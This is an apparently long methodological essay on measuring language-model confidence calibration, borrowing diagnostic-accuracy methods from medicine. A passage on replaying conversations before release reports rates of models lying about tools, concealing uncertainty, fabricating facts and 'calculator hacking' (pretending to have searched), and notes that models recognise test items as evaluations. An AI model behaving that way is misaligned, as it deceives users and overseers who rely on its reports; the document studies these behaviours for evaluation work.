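*Systematic Review* found that the sensitivity of an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis ranged from 12% to 93% across 151 studies. In cohort studies of patients with early disease, the second-generation test had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 96%. Most of the 151 studies used a case-control design, which overestimated sensitivity. Studies of patients with established arthritis also overestimated it, so some of the inflation comes from the stage of the disease rather than from how patients were recruited.

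The average size of the inflation is harder to establish. The fivefold increase in the diagnostic odds ratio mentioned earlier, for designs comparing severe cases with healthy controls, came from only five studies. Across 218 earlier test evaluations, using a separate control group was associated with an odds ratio 3.0 times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). At a specificity of 96%, tripling the odds ratio would raise a sensitivity of 57% to 80%. But among 705 studies in a later set of 49 meta-analyses, the average effect of a case-control design was not statistically clear.

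These results may conflict less than they seem to. *Spectrum bias* reports that case-control studies without the extreme groups gave estimates similar to those of cohort studies. Separate recruitment probably distorts estimates most when it leaves out patients between the extremes. Studies that did not enrol consecutive patients also overstated the odds ratio by about 50%.

### The same design for a language model

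A case-control study of confidence scores might compare 100 answers that users had reported as wrong with 100 that experts had confirmed as right. Accuracy would be 50% by design, so the calibration curve would be meaningless. Researchers could still calculate an AUROC, but it would be too high if users had reported only blatant errors.

A team following the preferred design first decides which product, users, languages and tools the result should cover. It then draws a random sample of answers from several weeks of that traffic, because 1,000 consecutive answers from a busy service might all come from the same few minutes or from one automated job. The team also has to decide whether to sample answers or conversations, since a long conversation counts for more if every answer is equally likely to be selected.

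Next, people grade every sampled answer, including the unclear ones, because leaving those out may have inflated the results of the small ultrasound studies. The team should report how many requests it set aside because they have no right answer. The graders should not see the confidence score, because they might accept a doubtful answer if they saw a score of 0.95 next to it. Finally, the team reports the case mix, so that others can judge how far the result applies to their own users.

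The grading standard should also be the same at every level of confidence. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of a simple test for ruling out elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result had an X-ray. Most of those with a negative result only had a telephone call a week or so later, but 181 did have an X-ray. When de Groot's team used these 181 patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown for everyone, the share of negative results that were correct fell below the required 97%. A company would make the same mistake if it had specialists check a model's low-confidence answers and used a quick automatic test for the rest.

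### Verification bias

Many teams already have people reviewing low-confidence answers, but using those reviews as evaluation data introduces error because low-confidence answers are overrepresented. For example, reviewers might check 80% of low-confidence answers and only 10% of high-confidence ones. In medicine, this error is called partial verification bias, and it arises because doctors are more likely to order the reference standard after a positive test.

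| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 80 |
| Answers checked | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong answers found | 4 | 64 |
| Weight of each checked answer | 10 | 1.25 |
| Estimated wrong answers | 40 | 80 |

The reviewers find 68 errors, and 64 of them have low confidence, so low confidence seems to catch 94% of errors. Among all answers, it catches 80 of 120 errors, or 67%. The checked answers also underestimate how often correct answers have high confidence, giving 44% when the true figure is 86%. Accuracy is 72% among the checked answers, compared with 88% among all answers.

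The calibration curve is still correct, because accuracy is 95% at high confidence and 60% at low confidence both among the checked answers and overall. Likewise, de Groot and colleagues explain that a medical test's predictive values are unbiased if the decision to check depends only on the test result. But ECE computed on the checked answers would be wrong, because low scores are far more common among them than in the traffic.

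Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. It assumes that unchecked answers are wrong as often as checked ones with the same score. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* gives the formula, which in this case is

errors among unchecked answers = share of checked answers that are wrong × number unchecked.

For high confidence, the estimated number of errors among the unchecked answers is 4/80 × 720 = 36, which makes 40 with the four already found. For low confidence, it is 64/160 × 40 = 16, which makes 80 with the 64 already found. Weighting each checked answer by the inverse of its checking rate, as in the table, gives the same totals.

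The corrected figure depends heavily on how many high-confidence errors the reviewers found. They found four, but if they had found two, low confidence would seem to catch 80% of errors, and if they had found six, 57%.

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, apply several corrections to accuracy estimates for a test that looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Of 900 patients, only 88 had a biopsy. Sensitivity was 79% among those 88 and 29% (interval 13% to 45%) after the Begg and Greenes correction. That correction may well have gone too far. The published percentages imply that 51 of the biopsied patients had a negative test and that seven of those had cancer, so the method assumes that about one in seven of the other patients with a negative test also had cancer. But doctors presumably had some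 other reason to order a biopsy for those 51, so their risk was probably higher than that of the patients with a negative test and no biopsy.

User complaints cause the same problem for language models. Suppose the 80 high-confidence answers that reviewers check all drew user complaints, and 30 of them are wrong. Giving each answer a weight of 10 produces an estimate of 300 high-confidence errors instead of 40, so only 21% of all errors appear to be among the low-confidence answers. The calibration curve is also wrong, because accuracy at high confidence appears to be 62.5% instead of 95%.

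The team can still use complaints if it treats them as a separate group. It checks all 80 answers that drew complaints and gives each a weight of 1. It also checks a random tenth of the other 720 high-confidence answers, which contain ten errors, and gives each a weight of 10. On average it will find 30 errors among the complaints and one among the rest, for a weighted total of 40. The team knows the checking rates exactly because it selects answers with a random number generator, whereas medical researchers usually have to guess why doctors checked some patients and not others. De Groot and colleagues stress that the available data can't test such a guess.

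### How many answers to grade

For a random sample of n answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ n).

With 100 graded answers and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Halving it takes 400 answers. These figures are for a single confidence bin, so a curve with ten equally filled bins needs 1,000 graded answers for a margin of about 8 points in each. If only 5% of answers fall in a bin, a simple random sample needs about 2,000 answers to get 100 from that bin.

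*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reports a common rule of thumb that a validation study of a medical model should have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. If 5% of a system's answers are wrong, meeting the same standard means grading about 2,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones. Newer methods instead set the sample size by the precision the researchers want.

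Stratified sampling makes better use of the limited number of answers a team can grade. The team divides the traffic into strata by score, language or topic, samples each at a rate it chooses, and weights the results by the inverse of that rate. For example, a random sample of 1,000 answers would include only about 20 in a language that accounts for 2% of traffic. The team can instead grade 200 in that language and give each a tenth of the weight it would have in the random sample.

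The best allocation depends on what the team wants to know. For overall accuracy, the most efficient number of labels in each stratum is proportional to

number of answers in the stratum × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)).

In the verification example, reviewers made two thirds of their 240 checks on low-confidence answers, which make up a fifth of the traffic. Even with correct weighting, the margin of error on overall accuracy is 4.1 points, no better than checking 240 answers chosen at random would give. Checking 154 high-confidence answers and 86 low-confidence ones would reduce the margin to 3.4 points.

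The error rate among answers that nobody reviews is often more important, and the existing checks are even less useful for estimating it. If a team checks 80 high-confidence answers and finds four errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Reviewers normally concentrate on low-confidence answers, so a team that wants to know whether its confidence threshold is safe has to check extra answers above it.

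### Combining human and automatic grades

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a way to use such grades safely in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). In all of their test applications, intervals that treated machine predictions as true missed the true value. Their method uses a small set of human labels to correct the predictions:

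estimate = average automatic grade on all answers + average of (human grade − automatic grade) on the answers people graded.

Suppose an automatic grader marks 86% of 10,000 answers as right. People grade a random 200 of them and mark 80% as right, while the automatic grader marks 85% of the same 200 as right. The automatic grader's figure is 5 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 86% − 5% = 81%. If the human and automatic grades differ on 18 of the 200 answers, the margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with 5.5 for the human grades alone. Using the automatic grades reduces the margin of error about as much as grading 150 more answers by hand would.

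A poor automatic grader can make the estimate less precise than one based on human grades alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version, PPI++, that adjusts how much the automatic grades contribute. If those grades contain no information, the best adjustment is to ignore them.

Raw agreement doesn't show whether a grader is informative. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, on a dataset of about 55,000 comparisons, so its choices carried some information about people's preferences. But if a person and an automatic grader each marked 80% of answers as right, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same agreement rate would mean that the automatic grades carried no information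 about the person's grades.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the automatic grader as a diagnostic test and corrects for its sensitivity (the share of right answers it marks right) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it marks wrong). The standard correction is

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The spectrum effect applies here too. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% on a benchmark with obvious errors, but catches only half of the subtler errors in answers to users' questions. If true accuracy in use is 80%, the grader marks 86% of answers as right, and correcting for its benchmark error rates still gives an estimate of 86%. People therefore have to grade some answers from the same traffic to measure the grader's error rates in use.

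When human grades are used to correct an automated grader, a calibration curve needs a separate correction at each confidence level. The grader may share the misconceptions behind the model's confident errors, so it could overstate accuracy most where the confidence score is highest. Correcting every bin by the same 5 points would hide this. The basic formula also assumes simple random sampling. If people grade a larger share of some strata than others, each graded answer has to be weighted by the inverse of its probability of selection. If the team chooses which answers to grade next based on the results so far, it needs one of the newer methods for adaptive sampling.

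Human graders also make mistakes, which matter most where the model's errors are rare. In the verification example, suppose people check all 1,000 answers but mislabel 5% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. They would mark 38 of the 760 right high-confidence answers as wrong, almost as many as the 40 real errors in that group. Accuracy at high confidence would appear to be 90.5% instead of 95%, while accuracy at low confidence would hardly change. The low-confidence group would appear to contain 52% of all errors instead of 67%. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig describe the same pattern in medicine in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, where an unreliable reference standard lowers measured sensitivity most when the disease is rare.

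### Replaying real conversations before release

All these designs need traffic from the system under test, which doesn't exist until the system is in use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation instead has the new model reply to conversations that users held with an older one, as in the WildChat test described earlier. After release, researchers compare the rates of undesired behaviour in these replies with the rates in real traffic.

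OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as large. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

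*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers 20 behaviours in each of three models. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The researchers registered a first set before the model's release, then improved their method and registered a second set after release but before looking at the outcomes. They scored the second set, and corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the results.

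The obvious alternative to a simulation is to assume that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. It was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. There were 11 of these, and the simulation did better on eight. The table shows four of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

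| | Forecast | Previous model | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339 | 244 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools very well. For concealing uncertainty and fabricating facts, the two behaviours most closely related to confidence, the previous model's rate was a better predictor than the simulation. The simulation's largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

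Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools worked. Williams and colleagues separated these errors from the effect of changing conversations by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic as well as on GPT-5.2's. With a perfect simulation of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The mix of conversations therefore seems to have changed only moderately between these two models. The researchers caution that a major new capability could change the mix much more.

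Models also rarely classify real conversations as evaluations. GPT-5.2 did so for about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones, compared with 99% to 100% of the items in six groups of conventional tests. If models state their confidence differently when they detect a test, replaying real conversations would also reduce that distortion.

### From behaviour rates to a calibration curve

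Deployment Simulation forecasts how often a model does something undesirable. It doesn't measure calibration, because the graders don't compare a confidence score with whether the answer is right. A team could extend the design by having the new model produce an answer and a confidence score for each sampled conversation, using the same method as the planned product. People would grade a stratified sample of the answers, and an automatic grader would grade the rest. The team would publish the predicted calibration curve and the share of answers above the product's confidence threshold, then repeat the measurement on live traffic after release.

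Replaying old conversations with a newer model would still present some difficulties. The right answer to a question may have changed since the user asked it, so graders would have to judge answers as of a fixed date, and the model's search tool would have to return results from that date. A conversation may also contain a follow-up question that the user asked only because the older model answered badly. A better model would have answered properly the first time, so replaying such conversations gives it too many difficult questions.

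The forecasts would also have to be more accurate than current ones. If 20% of answers at some score are wrong, a forecast off by a factor of 1.5 would put the figure at 13% or 30%. The factor of 1.5 comes from forecasts of much rarer events, though, and error rates this high may be easier to predict.

Tool use makes replay harder, because a new model can't safely repeat actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to information including the original session, the code and past tool responses, a second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without that information, the figure was 11.6%.

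### Privacy and access to traffic

Random sampling requires a person or a system to read private conversations. For Deployment Simulation, OpenAI again used only ChatGPT conversations from users who share their data. It removed identifying information automatically and reported only aggregate results. It also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers who use its models through an API. Each exclusion narrows the population the results apply to. Removing names can also affect grading, because a grader can't check an answer about a person whose name is missing.

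Outside researchers can't draw such a sample, and public collections such as WildChat are only a partial substitute. A developer could help without releasing conversations by publishing the share of its traffic in each stratum, or by running an outside group's sampling and grading plan on its own data. Companies that build products on someone else's model usually have their own users' questions, so they can measure calibration for their own use even if the model's developer never publishes a calibration curve.

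### Repeating the measurement locally

Hospitals are in a similar position when they adopt a risk model developed elsewhere. Binuya and colleagues reviewed 70 papers offering guidance on this and found no agreement on how many validations are enough. A model that works in general practice needs a new test before a specialist clinic uses it. It also needs monitoring over time, because changes in patients or medical practice can cause calibration drift.

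A language-model system can drift faster. A new model version, prompt, search tool, routing rule or group of users is a reason to measure again immediately. Regular checks are worthwhile even without an obvious change. Williams and colleagues found that rates of undesired behaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system's instructions may explain some of that variation.

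An evaluation can sample real use by grading a small number of random answers every week. If accuracy is 80%, grading 50 answers gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. Pooling 13 weeks of answers reduces the margin to about 3 points, provided that nothing important changed during those weeks.

The guidance that Binuya and colleagues reviewed recommends a calibration plot with at least two summary numbers. One compares average predicted risk with the observed rate, like the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The other is the calibration slope, which for a confidence score comes from fitting

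logit of accuracy = a + slope × logit of score.

A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the slope is 1 on the balanced benchmark and about 0.36 when only 10% of questions are easy, so lowering every score by the same amount would not fully correct the overconfidence.

### What to report

Medical journals have reporting guidelines for this kind of study: STARD for diagnostic tests and TRIPOD for prediction models. Neither was written for language models' confidence scores, but their main concerns carry over. An adapted list could be short:

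- The intended use, and the exact system tested: model version, prompt, tools, and method of producing the confidence score.
- The dates and source of the sample, the chance of selection in each stratum, and every exclusion with its count.
- Who or what graded the answers, against which standard, whether they could see the score, and how often graders disagreed.
- The number of answers that nobody could grade, and how the analysis treated them.
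- The case mix: the shares of topics, languages and difficulty levels, the overall accuracy, and the distribution of scores.
- A calibration plot with the number of graded answers and a margin of error at each point, together with the average gap and the slope.
- Coverage and the error rate among released answers at the threshold in use, with margins of error.
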